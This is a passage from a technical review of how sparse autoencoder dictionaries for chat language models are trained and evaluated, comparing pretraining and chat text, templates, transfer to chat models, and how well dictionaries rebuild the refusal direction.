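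Because this recipe draws documents from the same source for both sets of dictionaries, a difference between them must come mainly from the model or the template. A developer who had also switched to conversations could not have separated the effects of the model and template from the effect of the text.

### Pretraining text first, then conversations

For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues stopped using the wrapped documents. They started each dictionary for a Gemma 3 chat model as a copy of the corresponding base-model dictionary, then fine-tuned the copy on the chat model's own rollouts, using user prompts from two public datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They did this for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million latents.

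Rollouts matter for behaviours like refusal. If a recorded conversation contains another chatbot's helpful answer to a request that Gemma would have refused, the activations on that answer come from text that Gemma would rarely produce. With rollouts, the activations come from Gemma's own response to the prompt.

The amount of chat text used in this second stage is unknown. The technical paper and its appendices give no token count for either stage. The paper also omits how many prompts came from each collection and how often the models refused. McDougall and colleagues' model card for the chat version of Gemma 3 4B lists layers, widths and sparsity levels but no training text. One line lists the 270M base model as the source of the activations, apparently a copying error.

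In training the base dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues raised the sparsity penalty gradually over the first 50,000 steps, with 4,096 activations per step, so any dictionary that completed this phase saw at least 205 million activations. The true number is probably in the billions, because they say they describe the training in detail only where it differs from the first Gemma Scope, most of whose dictionaries were trained on 8 billion tokens. For the chat stage, one 300-token reply to each of a million prompts would total 300 million tokens, less than 4% of that 8 billion.

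Such a figure would still not be a chat share in the sense of $p$, because the mixture formula assumes a single average over both kinds of text throughout training. Here the chat share is near zero in the first stage and 100% in the second. In the second stage, no term in the loss rewards a latent for being useful on web pages. Pretraining text influences the final dictionary only through the starting point for fine-tuning, and how much of that influence survives depends on how long the fine-tuning lasts.

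Judging by the web-text experiments of Koriagin and colleagues, even 300 million chat tokens might be plenty for reconstruction at widths up to about 128,000. It is harder to tell whether the fine-tuned dictionaries gained latents for rare assistant behaviour.

### Chat text only

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, trained dictionaries for seven models from the Llama and Qwen2.5 families on chat text alone. They combined WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M with three other public datasets made for instruction tuning. After removing near-duplicates, they had about 4.8 million examples, which they put into each model's chat template. They kept the replies already in the datasets rather than generating new ones with each model.

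Each dictionary was trained on 41 million tokens, about a hundredth as many as the smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries. The collection has 4.8 million examples, which works out to fewer than nine tokens per example, so most of it must have gone unused. The dictionaries have 8 or 16 times as many latents as the activation has entries, which is 32,768 latents for Llama 3.1 8B.

A small amount of chat text can provide more examples of assistant states than a large amount of pretraining text. The hypothetical state from earlier would appear about 20,000 times in 41 million chat tokens but 800 times in 8 billion pretraining tokens.

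Li and colleagues also changed the layout of the text by processing each conversation separately, a method they call FAST. Many developers instead join documents end to end and cut the result into blocks of equal length. A conversation may then begin halfway through a block, and the model can attend to unrelated text from the previous document. Li and colleagues list Llama Scope among the suites that use joined blocks. But in the Llama Scope paper, He and colleagues describe cutting each document at 1,024 tokens and placing a start token before it, which sounds more like separate processing.

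The experiment compares three recipes with the same number of training tokens: the Pile in joined blocks, chat text in joined blocks, and chat text with each conversation kept separate. The table gives the reconstruction error on special tokens, which include the control tokens, for a ReLU dictionary of Qwen2.5 7B. The error is on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so a drop of one unit halves the error. The last column gives the share of latents in a Llama 3.2 3B dictionary that GPT-4o rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for having a clear pattern.

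| Text | Layout | Error on special tokens (log scale) | Latents rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | Joined blocks | 5.20 | 7.0% |
| Chat | Joined blocks | 1.51 | 10.2% |
| Chat | Separate conversations | 0.65 | 21.1% |

Replacing the Pile with chat text cut the error on special tokens by a factor of about 13, and separating the conversations cut it by a further factor of 1.8. Separating the conversations had the larger effect on the ratings, improving them by 11 percentage points, compared with 3 for the switch to chat text.

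The gain from chat text is much smaller when error is measured over all tokens. For one Llama 3.2 3B dictionary, changing the text reduced this error by roughly 15%, and changing the layout reduced it by another 2%. The large improvement on special tokens is expected because the Pile contains hardly any of them. The comparison changes both the template and the conversations inside it, so this improvement may come more from the template. Training a dictionary on Pile documents in the chat template, following the approach of Lieberum and colleagues, would have separated the two effects.

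Li and colleagues tested all three recipes on 5,000 further conversations from their own collection. This is a fair test for studying conversations, but it favours chat training by design, so the results don't measure how much a chat-only dictionary loses on ordinary documents.

They explain the benefit of separate conversations in terms of noise. If $g$ is the gradient from one batch (the direction in which training adjusts the dictionary), they measure

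$$\text{GSNR} = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[g] \rVert_2^2}{\text{Var}(g)}$$

which is high when different batches push the dictionary in similar directions. Unrelated text earlier in a block adds a disturbance to the gradient. If that disturbance averages out to zero and is uncorrelated with the rest, it raises the denominator and leaves the numerator alone. At the start of training on Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio was 0.50 for separate conversations, 0.24 for chat text in blocks and 0.26 for the Pile in blocks. Placing 512 tokens of unrelated text before each conversation also lowered it.

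The two block recipes have almost the same ratio, so this kind of noise can't explain why chat text did better than the Pile. The effect of layout also has a rival explanation. The first token of a sequence often has an unusually large activation. Separate conversations contain one such token each, whereas blocks contain one per 2,048 tokens. If Li and colleagues kept these tokens in the training data, their large, similar activations could make the gradient more consistent. Adding 512 tokens to each conversation would dilute these first tokens, so that experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

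Maximum length, at least, does not explain FAST's lower error. FAST allowed up to 8,192 tokens per conversation, compared with 2,048 for the blocks, but 96.6% of the conversations fit within 2,048. When Li and colleagues applied the 2,048-token limit to FAST for one dictionary of Llama 3.1 8B, the error barely changed and remained well below the error with chat text in blocks.

### Mixtures and the missing middle

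One small community release combines chat and pretraining text from the start. HuggingAnalist's *sae qwen2.5 0.5B res* describes dictionaries for seven layers of the chat version of Qwen2.5 0.5B, each with 14,336 latents and trained on 100 million tokens. The training data consist of worked mathematics problems, pairs of replies from Anthropic's HH-RLHF safety data, prompts from a jailbreak benchmark (requests designed to get past a model's refusals), and web pages from FineWeb-Edu.

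This selection looks well suited to finding refusal latents, since it deliberately includes requests that a chat model should decline. But the list of training details doesn't give the shares of the four sources, so nobody could reproduce the recipe or estimate $p$ from the list alone. A 1% share of safety data would be a million tokens, while a 40% share would be 40 million, about as much as the whole training set of Li and colleagues.

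Li and colleagues compare a chat share of 0% with one of 100%, as does *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, so neither comparison shows how the benefit grows between those shares. If the frequency argument is right, most of the benefit should come from the first small additions of chat text. Adding the 41 million chat tokens that Li and colleagues used to the 4 billion pretraining tokens of a small Gemma Scope dictionary would give a chat share of only 1%, which already made a large difference in the invented example.

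A useful experiment would keep the model, width, template and total number of tokens fixed, and train dictionaries with different shares of chat text, such as 0%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 100%. Researchers would then score each dictionary on both chat and pretraining text and check directly for particular assistant latents. At 41 million tokens per dictionary, this would take very little compute compared with Gemma Scope. Small runs might understate what a wide dictionary learns from billions of tokens, but they would show whether the gains level off after the first few percent of chat text.

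### The recipes side by side

Summary tables can omit important differences between suites. The comparison by He, Wang and colleagues lists the training data of Gemma Scope 2 only as "Proprietary", although its chat-model dictionaries used public prompts. They also distinguish their suite from Qwen-Scope by saying that Qwen-Scope targets base models, although it includes one chat model.

In the table below, "none added" means the developers included no dedicated chat dataset, and a dash means their description of the training data gives no figure. Widths and token counts are per dictionary.

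| Suite | Model | Text | Chat template | Chat share | Tokens | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues, main release | Gemma 2 base (2B, 9B, 27B) | Gemma 1 pretraining distribution | No | None added | 4 to 16 billion | 16K to 1M |
| He and colleagues, Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B base | SlimPajama | No | None added | – | 32K, 128K |
| McDougall and colleagues, base models | Gemma 3 base (270M to 27B) | Gemma 3 pretraining distribution | No | None added | – | 16K to 1M |
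| *Qwen-Scope*, base models | Six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 base models | In-house pretraining data | None mentioned | None added | – | 32K to 128K |
| *Qwen-Scope*, chat model | Qwen3.5 27B chat | In-house pretraining data | None mentioned | None added | – | 80K |
| He, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3 chat (1.7B, 4B, 8B) | FineWeb-Edu | None mentioned | None added | 5 to 9 billion | 16K, 65K |
| Lieberum and colleagues, chat model | Gemma 2 9B chat | Gemma 1 pretraining distribution | Yes | None added | 4 or 8 billion | 16K, 131K |
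| McDougall and colleagues, chat models | Gemma 3 chat (270M to 27B) | Pretraining text, then rollouts | Presumably, for the rollouts | 100% in the second stage | – | 16K to 1M |
| Li and colleagues | Seven Llama and Qwen2.5 models | Five chat and instruction collections | Yes | 100% | 41 million | 8 or 16 times the activation size |
| HuggingAnalist | Qwen2.5 0.5B chat | Mathematics, safety data, jailbreak prompts, FineWeb-Edu | None mentioned | – | 100 million | 14K |

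## How well pretraining dictionaries reconstruct chat activations

A researcher who wants to study a chat model often finds only a dictionary trained on its base model and on web text. Such a dictionary works well by the usual scores. In most tests, it disturbs the chat model's predictions only slightly more than a dictionary trained on the chat model, although it leaves more of the variation in activations unexplained. But most of these tests compare dictionaries that were all trained on pretraining text, so they measure the effect of training on the base model instead of the chat model much more than the effect of adding chat text.

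### Changing only the model

In July 2024, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* trained one dictionary on Mistral 7B and another on its chat version, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Both had about 131,000 latents and were trained on the residual stream halfway through the model, using 800 million tokens of the Pile. The paper then tested each dictionary on both models with 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of the Pile and no chat template, so only the model changed between training and testing. It excluded fewer than 1% of activations, which were unusually large and mostly on special tokens, because each dictionary reconstructed the other model's large activations very badly.

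| Dictionary | Model tested | L0 | Loss without and with dictionary | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 1.51, 1.63 | 98.71% | 68.1% |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 1.51, 1.79 | 96.82% | 52.6% |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 1.70, 1.78 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 1.70, 1.80 | 98.85% | 60.9% |

On the chat model, the base dictionary recovers 98.85% of the loss and the chat model's own dictionary 99.01%, which looks like a tie. The raw losses show where the first figure comes from. With the activations set to zero, the loss is 10.37, so

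$$1 - \frac{1.80 - 1.70}{10.37 - 1.70} = 1 - \frac{0.10}{8.67} \approx 98.85\%$$

A model would get a loss of 10.37 by guessing evenly among all 32,000 tokens in Mistral's vocabulary, since $\ln 32{,}000 \approx 10.37$. Because this baseline is so poor, a dictionary that raised the loss twice as much would still recover 97.7%. *Aligned Training* (2026) still reports this measure for dictionaries trained on the Pile and tested on OpenWebText.

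A more useful yardstick is post-training, which raised Mistral's loss on the Pile from 1.51 to 1.70. The base dictionary adds another 0.10, about half that increase. The chat model's own dictionary adds 0.08 according to the rounded losses, or 0.086 when calculated from its recovered-loss score of 99.01%. By the second figure, the base dictionary raises the loss by roughly a sixth more than the chat dictionary does, although their recovered-loss scores differ by only 0.16 percentage points.

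The two dictionaries differ more clearly in explained variance. The base dictionary leaves 39.1% of the variance in the chat model's activations unexplained, compared with 30.8% for the chat dictionary, even though it activates 25% more latents. At equal L0, the gap would probably be wider.

In the same experiment on Qwen1.5 0.5B, which dictionary did better depended on the measure. On the chat model, the base dictionary raised the loss less than the chat model's own dictionary did (0.24 against 0.43), but it also explained less of the variance (59.2% against 76.1%).

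On the first version of Gemma 2B, the base model's dictionary failed to transfer to the chat model. It raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12, not far from the 12.45 that uniform guessing would give, and its squared error was 16 times the variance of the activations. The chat model's own dictionary raised the loss by only 0.06 and explained 79.1% of the variance. The researchers attribute the failure to the weights, which differ far more between this base and chat model than is usual after fine-tuning.

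*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), a study of models trained on their own output, offers a simplified theory of such failures. It replaces the sparse autoencoder with a linear one, which can reconstruct only the part of the activations in a fixed subspace. If further training moves much of the variation out of that subspace, a frozen dictionary can't reconstruct it, and the error grows with the size of the shift. The theory doesn't predict which layers' activations will shift most, so a developer still has to measure that.

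A later project from an AI safety course made such a measurement before testing any dictionaries. It used a Mistral 7B fine-tuned on mathematics and a Gemma 2B fine-tuned on Python code. The Gemma model was built on the chat version of the first-generation Gemma. The project ran each model and its base model on the same text, and the average cosine similarity between their activations was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma.

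The base dictionaries performed about as well as expected from those similarities. On the Mistral pair, the loss increase went from 0.15 on the base model to 0.16 on the mathematical model, while explained variance fell from 68% to 58%. On the Gemma pair, the loss increase went from 0.51 to 4.21, and explained variance became heavily negative. Two pairs don't establish a rule, but comparing activations is a sensible check before reusing a dictionary because it takes very little compute and requires no new dictionary.

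The failure does not seem to extend to Gemma 2. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) wanted to remove hazardous biological knowledge from the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, but Gemma Scope has dictionaries only for the base version of that model. They therefore tested one of these dictionaries on both versions, using 409,000 tokens of OpenWebText. Replacing activations with the dictionary's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.863 on the base model and 0.886 on the chat model. Both increases are several times larger than those on Mistral, so the dictionary reconstructed neither model's activations well, but the increase was only about 3% larger on the chat model than on the base model.

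### Moving from web pages to conversations

For a more realistic test of how people use chat models, the July 2024 study had Mistral-7B-Instruct answer about 50 instructions from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, always choosing the most likely next token. It then scored the two Pile-trained dictionaries separately on the replies and the instructions. The text and formatting in this test differ from what both dictionaries were trained on, and the base dictionary was also trained on a different model.

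| Tokens scored | Dictionary | L0 | Change in loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | Chat | 168 | +0.30 | 54.4% |
| Replies | Base | 190 | +0.33 | 49.7% |
| Instructions | Chat | 95 | −0.08 | 62.6% |
| Instructions | Base | 147 | 0.00 | 52.3% |

On the replies, the two dictionaries again perform similarly, but both do much worse than on the Pile. The loss increase more than triples, even though more latents are active. Without a dictionary, the loss on the replies is 0.16, which corresponds to a typical probability of 85% for the next token. That probability falls to 61% with the base dictionary and 63% with the chat dictionary. Moving from the Pile to replies therefore worsened reconstruction far more than moving from one model to the other.

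The researchers took this as a sign that training on some instruction data might help. That is plausible, but replies may instead be harder for any dictionary to reconstruct at this number of active latents. Finding out would require testing a dictionary trained on conversations, which the researchers did not do. Their sample of 50 instructions was also small.

Li and colleagues trained dictionaries on the Pile and on conversations. Chat text reduced the reconstruction error, as described above, but its effect on the models' predictions was less clear. In the worst configuration, a Pile-trained dictionary changed the loss by 51%, and a dictionary trained on chat text joined into blocks the same way changed it by 41%. The change stayed below 1% in every configuration only when the researchers processed each conversation separately.

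Lieberum and colleagues ran a larger transfer test for Gemma Scope. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to generate 1,024 replies to prompts from the data Google had used to fine-tune Gemini 1.0 Ultra. They then reconstructed the activations on these replies with their base-model dictionaries and with the ones they had trained on the chat model. For the base dictionaries, the model, text and template all differed from training. The chat dictionaries had been trained on the same model and template, but with pretraining documents in place of requests, so the replies differed from their training data too.

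Both the base and chat dictionaries raised the loss only a little, and the base dictionaries raised it slightly more. The gap in unexplained variance was larger, as it was for Mistral. Lieberum and colleagues tested whether a difference in the overall size of chat activations explained the gap. Rescaling them to the average length of the base model's activations reduced the number of active latents but slightly worsened the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, so size alone does not account for the gap.

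Fine-tuning seems to mostly reweight features the base model already had, while adding some chat-specific ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. A base dictionary would already have latents for the reweighted features, which would only need to activate at different frequencies or strengths. It would have no latents for the new features, so they would show up as unexplained variance, but missing them would barely change the loss.

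The hypothesis fits the results, but Lieberum and colleagues present it as speculation. The same pattern could arise without new chat features if fine-tuning slightly rotated many old directions. The base latents would then no longer line up with them exactly, and small errors would accumulate across the activation, though these might have little effect on later layers. Distinguishing the two explanations would require examining the error, for example by checking whether it contains a direction that separates refused requests from accepted ones.

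He et al. tested Llama Scope on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, using about 4,000 WildChat conversations. They tested 64 dictionaries, covering two widths at each of the 32 layers. They report that neither loss increase nor L0 rose significantly except at the last layer, just before the model's final normalisation, and they don't explain the exception. For one dictionary of about 131,000 latents near the middle of the model, the loss increase was 0.090 on the chat model and 0.162 on the base model, with the same number of latents active.

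The experiment changed the model and the text at the same time, and presumably added a template. It also had no dictionary trained on the chat model for comparison, so it doesn't show how small the increase could have been.

Llama Scope's 1,024-token limit in training also makes its dictionaries less accurate on longer text. On documents of 8,192 tokens, the reconstruction error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on text like the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. Length alone is therefore likely to make the dictionaries somewhat less accurate late in a long conversation.

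The table compares the main tests. All the dictionaries in it were trained on pretraining text, and "changed" means different from what the base dictionary was trained on.

| Test | Model | Text | Template | Loss increase with base dictionary | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B chat, Pile | Changed | Same | None | 0.10 | 0.08, chat model's dictionary |
| Mistral 7B mathematics, original training text | Changed | Same | None | 0.16 | 0.15, same dictionary on base model |
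| Farrell and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B chat | Changed | Other web text | None | 0.886 | 0.863, same dictionary on base model |
| Mistral 7B chat, own replies | Changed | Changed | Added | 0.33 | 0.30, chat model's dictionary |
| Lieberum and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B chat | Changed | Changed | Added | Slightly above comparison | Chat model's dictionaries |
| He and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B chat | Changed | Changed | Presumably added | 0.090 | 0.162, same dictionary on base model |

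### Why losses on different texts are hard to compare

He and colleagues suggest that the result in the last row arises because the chat task is more robust to the dictionary's errors. They warn against reading it as evidence that Llama Scope works better on the chat model than on the base model. The text matters so much because of how the loss is defined.

At some position in a text, let $q$ be the distribution that the next token actually comes from, $p$ the model's prediction, and $p'$ its prediction with the dictionary in place. The expected loss increase there is

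$$\Delta = \sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{p'(y)} = \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p') - \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the second distribution is from the first. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The loss increase is therefore the change in the model's distance from the text. How far the dictionary has moved the model's predictions is a separate question, and the two agree only in special cases.

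One such case is text the model has sampled from its own predictions. Then $q = p$, the second term is zero, and the increase equals $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p')$, which cannot be negative. Lieberum and colleagues sampled Gemma's replies this way (at temperature 1), so their loss increases on replies measure how far each dictionary moved the predictions.

User messages are very different, because a dictionary can lower the model's loss on them. In the July 2024 test, Mistral's own dictionary lowered the loss on instructions by 0.08. For Qwen1.5 0.5B, the base dictionary lowered the chat model's loss on instructions from 4.20 to 3.69, while the chat model's own dictionary raised it to 6.55. Lieberum and colleagues also saw base dictionaries lower the loss on prompts. They point out that post-training doesn't teach a model to predict what users write. A base dictionary might pull the chat model's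 predictions back towards the base model's, which are better suited to human text. A low loss on user messages could then mean that the dictionary has removed something specific to the chat model.

The two Llama Scope figures differ in both $p$ and $q$. The base model was probably evaluated on held-out text from SlimPajama. The chat model was evaluated on WildChat, whose replies come from ChatGPT, so, like SlimPajama text, they are not samples from Llama's own predictions. Conversations may also contain more tokens that almost any model could predict. As an invented example, suppose that half of the tokens in the conversations are so easy that the dictionary does not raise the loss on them, and that it raises the loss on the other half by 0.18. The average increase is 0.09, even though the increase on the harder half exceeds the base model's average of 0.162.

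Explained variance also depends on the text, because the denominator is the variance of the activations on that text. A single direction can account for much of this variance, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses a second measure, which removes the direction of greatest variance before comparing the error with what remains. For example, if this direction accounts for 70% of the variance and a dictionary reconstructs it perfectly but leaves half of the remaining variance unexplained, the ordinary measure gives 15% unexplained and the second gives 50%. None of the transfer tests reports the second measure, so part of a high explained variance could come from one direction that has little to do with the content of the text.

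The fairest comparisons change only the dictionary and keep the chat model and the text fixed, as the July 2024 group and Lieberum and colleagues did. Even these results are averages over tokens.

### What an average can hide

Average loss can miss a large change in refusal. Suppose a chat model begins its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal 95% of the time, but only 5% of the time when a dictionary's reconstructions replace its activations. Researchers usually measure loss on an existing reply. If that reply is a refusal, the loss on its first token rises by $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$, but the later tokens may show little extra loss because the model can continue the refusal from its opening.

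Averaged over a reply of 300 tokens, the 2.9 becomes about 0.01. If only 1 conversation in 100 contains a refusal, the average over all conversations is about 0.0001. For comparison, the base and chat dictionaries for Mistral differed by 0.03 on replies in a test that used about 50 instructions. Two dictionaries can therefore have nearly the same average loss even if one preserves refusal and the other destroys it.

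Researchers could make this kind of test more sensitive by measuring the loss only on the first few tokens of replies to requests that the model normally refuses, or by letting the model write new replies with the dictionary in place and counting how often it refuses. Neither test shows whether a dictionary has a refusal latent, since many unrelated latents could together preserve the behaviour. But a dictionary that failed either test would be losing something that is not visible in the average loss.

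Some evidence suggests that the errors do concentrate on the tokens that shape the assistant's behaviour. Li and colleagues measured the divergence between a chat model's predictions with and without a dictionary, both over all tokens and on special tokens alone. For a Llama 3.1 8B dictionary trained on chat text in joined blocks, the divergence was 12 times higher on special tokens than overall. Processing conversations separately lowered both divergences, but the ratio between them rose to 22. The overall average therefore greatly understates the damage to predictions at the tokens that open a reply, even for dictionaries trained on the right text and template.

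A good average is also weak evidence that a dictionary has learned meaningful latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary dictionaries with versions in which part of the network stays frozen at random values. The frozen versions matched the trained ones on cross-entropy loss, but some explained less of the variance. Two versions with frozen decoder directions explained 27% and 43%, compared with 80.5% for a fully trained dictionary. In the transfer tests, base dictionaries look best when measured by loss increase, and this result suggests that it is easy to do well on that measure.

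Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more useful dictionary. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries trained on fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error and used far fewer latents than dictionaries trained on base models. But the base-model dictionaries were far better at the paper's task, detecting AI-written text. The comparison of errors isn't exact, because the researchers measured each dictionary's error on its own validation set.

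A dictionary with very poor average results can still contain useful latents. The course project compared how active 1,000 latents were on the base and fine-tuned models when both were given the same tokens. For the Mistral pair, the average correlation was 0.96. For the Gemma pair, where reconstruction had collapsed, it was 0.39, but about a tenth of the latents still had correlations above 0.8. These latents responded to much the same text in both models, which makes them candidates for reuse, although the project did not check what they meant in the fine-tuned model.

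Average scores are most useful for ruling a dictionary out. The collapse on the first Gemma 2B shows that its base dictionary cannot replace the chat model's activations, even if some individual latents still work. The better results on Mistral and Gemma 2 show that base dictionaries capture most of what those chat models use to predict ordinary text. Researchers studying grammar, subject matter or factual recall in those models can therefore reuse a base dictionary instead of training a new one. If a behaviour affects only a few tokens in a small share of conversations, average scores do not show whether the dictionary has a latent for it, spreads it across many latents, or misses it.

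Newer suites have not closed this gap. McDougall and colleagues note that researchers still have no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality. Unless they state otherwise, they evaluate Gemma Scope 2 on text from Gemma 3's pretraining distribution, even though the suite includes dictionaries fine-tuned on chat replies. They publish no comparison of those dictionaries with the base-model originals on conversations.

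## Testing dictionaries on the refusal direction

A more direct test takes a direction already known to affect the assistant's behaviour and measures how accurately a dictionary rebuilds it and how many latents that requires. The refusal direction suits this test because researchers can compute it from the chat model alone. In November 2024, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* used it to compare a dictionary trained on the Pile with one trained on conversations. The second did better on every measure, but the experiment used one small model and trained each dictionary only once.

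### How researchers compute the direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found the direction by subtracting one average from another. They took harmful instructions from four public safety datasets and harmless ones from Alpaca. They used 128 of each kind to compute candidate directions and another 32 of each to choose among them. They put each instruction into the model's chat template and recorded the activations at the control tokens after it. With $H$ for the harmful instructions and $S$ for the harmless ones, the candidate at layer $l$ and token position $i$ is

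$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

Whatever the two groups share, such as the template, cancels out. The length of $r$ is the distance between the two averages.

Each combination of layer and token position gives one candidate direction, so a model with 24 layers and Qwen's template, which adds five tokens after the request, has 120 candidates. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate with the strongest influence on refusal and little effect on the model's other behaviour. They found such a direction in all 13 chat models they studied, which ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

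The refusal direction is defined without using any dictionary, so as a test target it does not favour one dictionary over another from the start. It also concerns only a few tokens, and average scores can hide how a dictionary performs on them.

The refusal direction $r$ is a difference between averages, so it includes everything that separates the two sets of prompts, not only refusal. Harmful requests also differ from Alpaca's in subject and wording, and the model may represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A dictionary that reconstructs $r$ perfectly has captured all of these differences together.

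### One model, one template, two kinds of text

The 2024 post studied the chat version of Qwen1.5 0.5B at the residual stream of layer 13 of 24, where earlier work by the same team had found an effective refusal direction. It compared two ReLU dictionaries trained there on 400 million tokens, each with 32,768 latents. One was trained on the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, with all other training settings the same.

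The researchers formatted both the Pile and LMSYS text with Qwen's chat template, including the tokens where they later measured the refusal direction. Missing control tokens therefore can't explain a difference between the dictionaries. Each Pile document filled the user's turn and had no reply, while the LMSYS examples had both a request and a reply.

Because one dictionary saw no chat text and the other saw nothing else, the results cannot show how a mixture would have done.

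The researchers first scored both dictionaries on both kinds of text, using 20 examples of 2,048 tokens each:

| Training text | Test text | L0 | Loss increase | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 57 | 0.390 | 81.2% |
| Pile | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 75 | 0.502 | 75.4% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Pile | 71 | 0.616 | 74.2% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 0.280 | 80.8% |

Each dictionary did better on the text it was trained on. On conversations, the Pile dictionary used about a third more latents than the chat dictionary and still explained nearly 6 percentage points less of the variance. A researcher might accept this worse performance for the convenience of using an existing dictionary.

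Judging by the loss figures in the same table, the dictionary trained on chat text alone did worse outside its own text than the Pile dictionary did. On the Pile, it raised the loss 2.2 times as much as the Pile dictionary, while on conversations the Pile dictionary raised the loss only 1.3 times as much as the chat dictionary. This is a reason to train on a mixture if one dictionary has to serve both kinds of text.

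### Rebuilding the direction

To test a dictionary on refusal, the researchers took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. They reconstructed every activation with the dictionary, averaged the reconstructions for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. Because the decoder's constant offset is the same for both groups, it drops out. The rebuilt direction is then a weighted sum of latent directions:

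$$\hat{r} = \sum_i \delta_i\, d_i, \qquad \delta_i = \mathbb{E}_{H}[f_i(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S}[f_i(x)]$$

Here $\delta_i$ is how much more active latent $i$ is, on average, at the end of a harmful request than at the end of a harmless one. The researchers scaled every $d_i$ to length 1 so that the size of $\delta_i$ measures how much latent $i$ contributes.

The part of the refusal direction that the dictionary misses is a difference between two average errors:

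$$r - \hat{r} = \mathbb{E}_{H}[x - \hat{x}] - \mathbb{E}_{S}[x - \hat{x}]$$

An error that is the same on harmful and harmless requests cancels out, so a dictionary can reconstruct the last token of a prompt badly and still rebuild the refusal direction well. But even a small error can distort the direction if it differs systematically between the two groups, so the test can detect a problem that explained variance does not.

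The researchers compared $\hat{r}$ with $r$ using cosine similarity and relative error, $\lVert r - \hat{r} \rVert^2 / \lVert r \rVert^2$. Cosine similarity measures only how closely the two directions align, while relative error also depends on length. For example, a rebuilt direction that points the same way as $r$ but is half as long has a cosine similarity of 1 and a relative error of 25%. The chat dictionary was clearly better on both measures, even though it used fewer latents per token on chat text.

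A dictionary could rebuild the refusal direction accurately but be of little use for studying refusal if the result is a sum of hundreds of small contributions. The researchers therefore ranked each dictionary's latents by $|\delta_i|$, took the top $k$, and fitted new weights so that their weighted sum was as close as possible to $r$. The Pile dictionary needed more than 32 latents to get closer to $r$ than the chat dictionary did with its top latent alone.

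The ranking makes that number somewhat unfair to the Pile dictionary. The 32 latents with the largest $\delta_i$ are not necessarily the 32 that together fit $r$ best, so a better selection might have needed fewer. The Pile latent most closely aligned with the refusal direction was not among that dictionary's top three. It is mostly active on harmful words within a request, so it contributes less at the end of the prompt, where the researchers measured $\delta_i$. Searching for the best set of each size would have given a fairer count, though it seems unlikely to close a gap of more than 32 to 1.

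### The top latents

The researchers also interpreted the three latents with the largest $\delta_i$ in each dictionary by looking at the passages that activated them most in about 4 million tokens of LMSYS text.

| Dictionary | $\delta_i$ | Where the latent is most active |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | +1.55 | Control tokens at the end of harmful requests |
| Chat | +0.92 | Control tokens at the end of harmful requests, often sexual ones |
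| Chat | −0.79 | Control tokens at the end of harmless requests |
| Pile | +1.18 | Control tokens, often at the end of a reply |
| Pile | +0.99 | Line breaks and some control tokens, often in text about chemistry |
| Pile | −0.84 | Control tokens at the end of harmless requests |

The chat dictionary's latents make the refusal direction interpretable. Two are active just before a refusal and one just before a helpful answer. The Pile dictionary's two positive latents have no obvious connection with refusal.

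The last row shows that the Pile dictionary had learned a state specific to the end of a harmless prompt. This state is common in the Pile because the model would respond helpfully to nearly every document in it. The dictionary had no equivalent for harmful requests. Its nearest latent responded to mentions of harm in general, such as the words "bomb" and "terrorists". The researchers attribute this to harmful instructions being rarer in the Pile than other text about harm.

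The chemistry latent may capture a real part of $r$, because some harmful prompts ask about drugs or explosives and few Alpaca instructions do. The researchers describe their interpretations of the latents as shallow. They also looked for examples only in LMSYS text, which may contain few of the passages that would clarify the meaning of a latent learned from the Pile.

The chat dictionary's second latent might be an early sign of splitting, since it covers much the same situation as the first but leans towards one kind of request. When a reader of the post asked what would happen if someone trained a dictionary only on refusals, one author guessed that splitting would increase.

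In a causal test, the chat dictionary's most refusal-aligned latent also had more influence than the Pile dictionary's on whether the model refused.

### Separating the text from the model

A developer who wants a better dictionary for refusal could change the training text, the model that supplies the activations, or both. To compare these options, the researchers trained two more dictionaries on the base version of Qwen1.5 0.5B, one on chat and one on the Pile. They kept the same tokens, template and training settings. The two dictionaries represented the base model about equally well. Each tested on its own training text, the chat dictionary explained 80.1% of the variance with 54 active latents, and the Pile dictionary explained 79.3% with 56.

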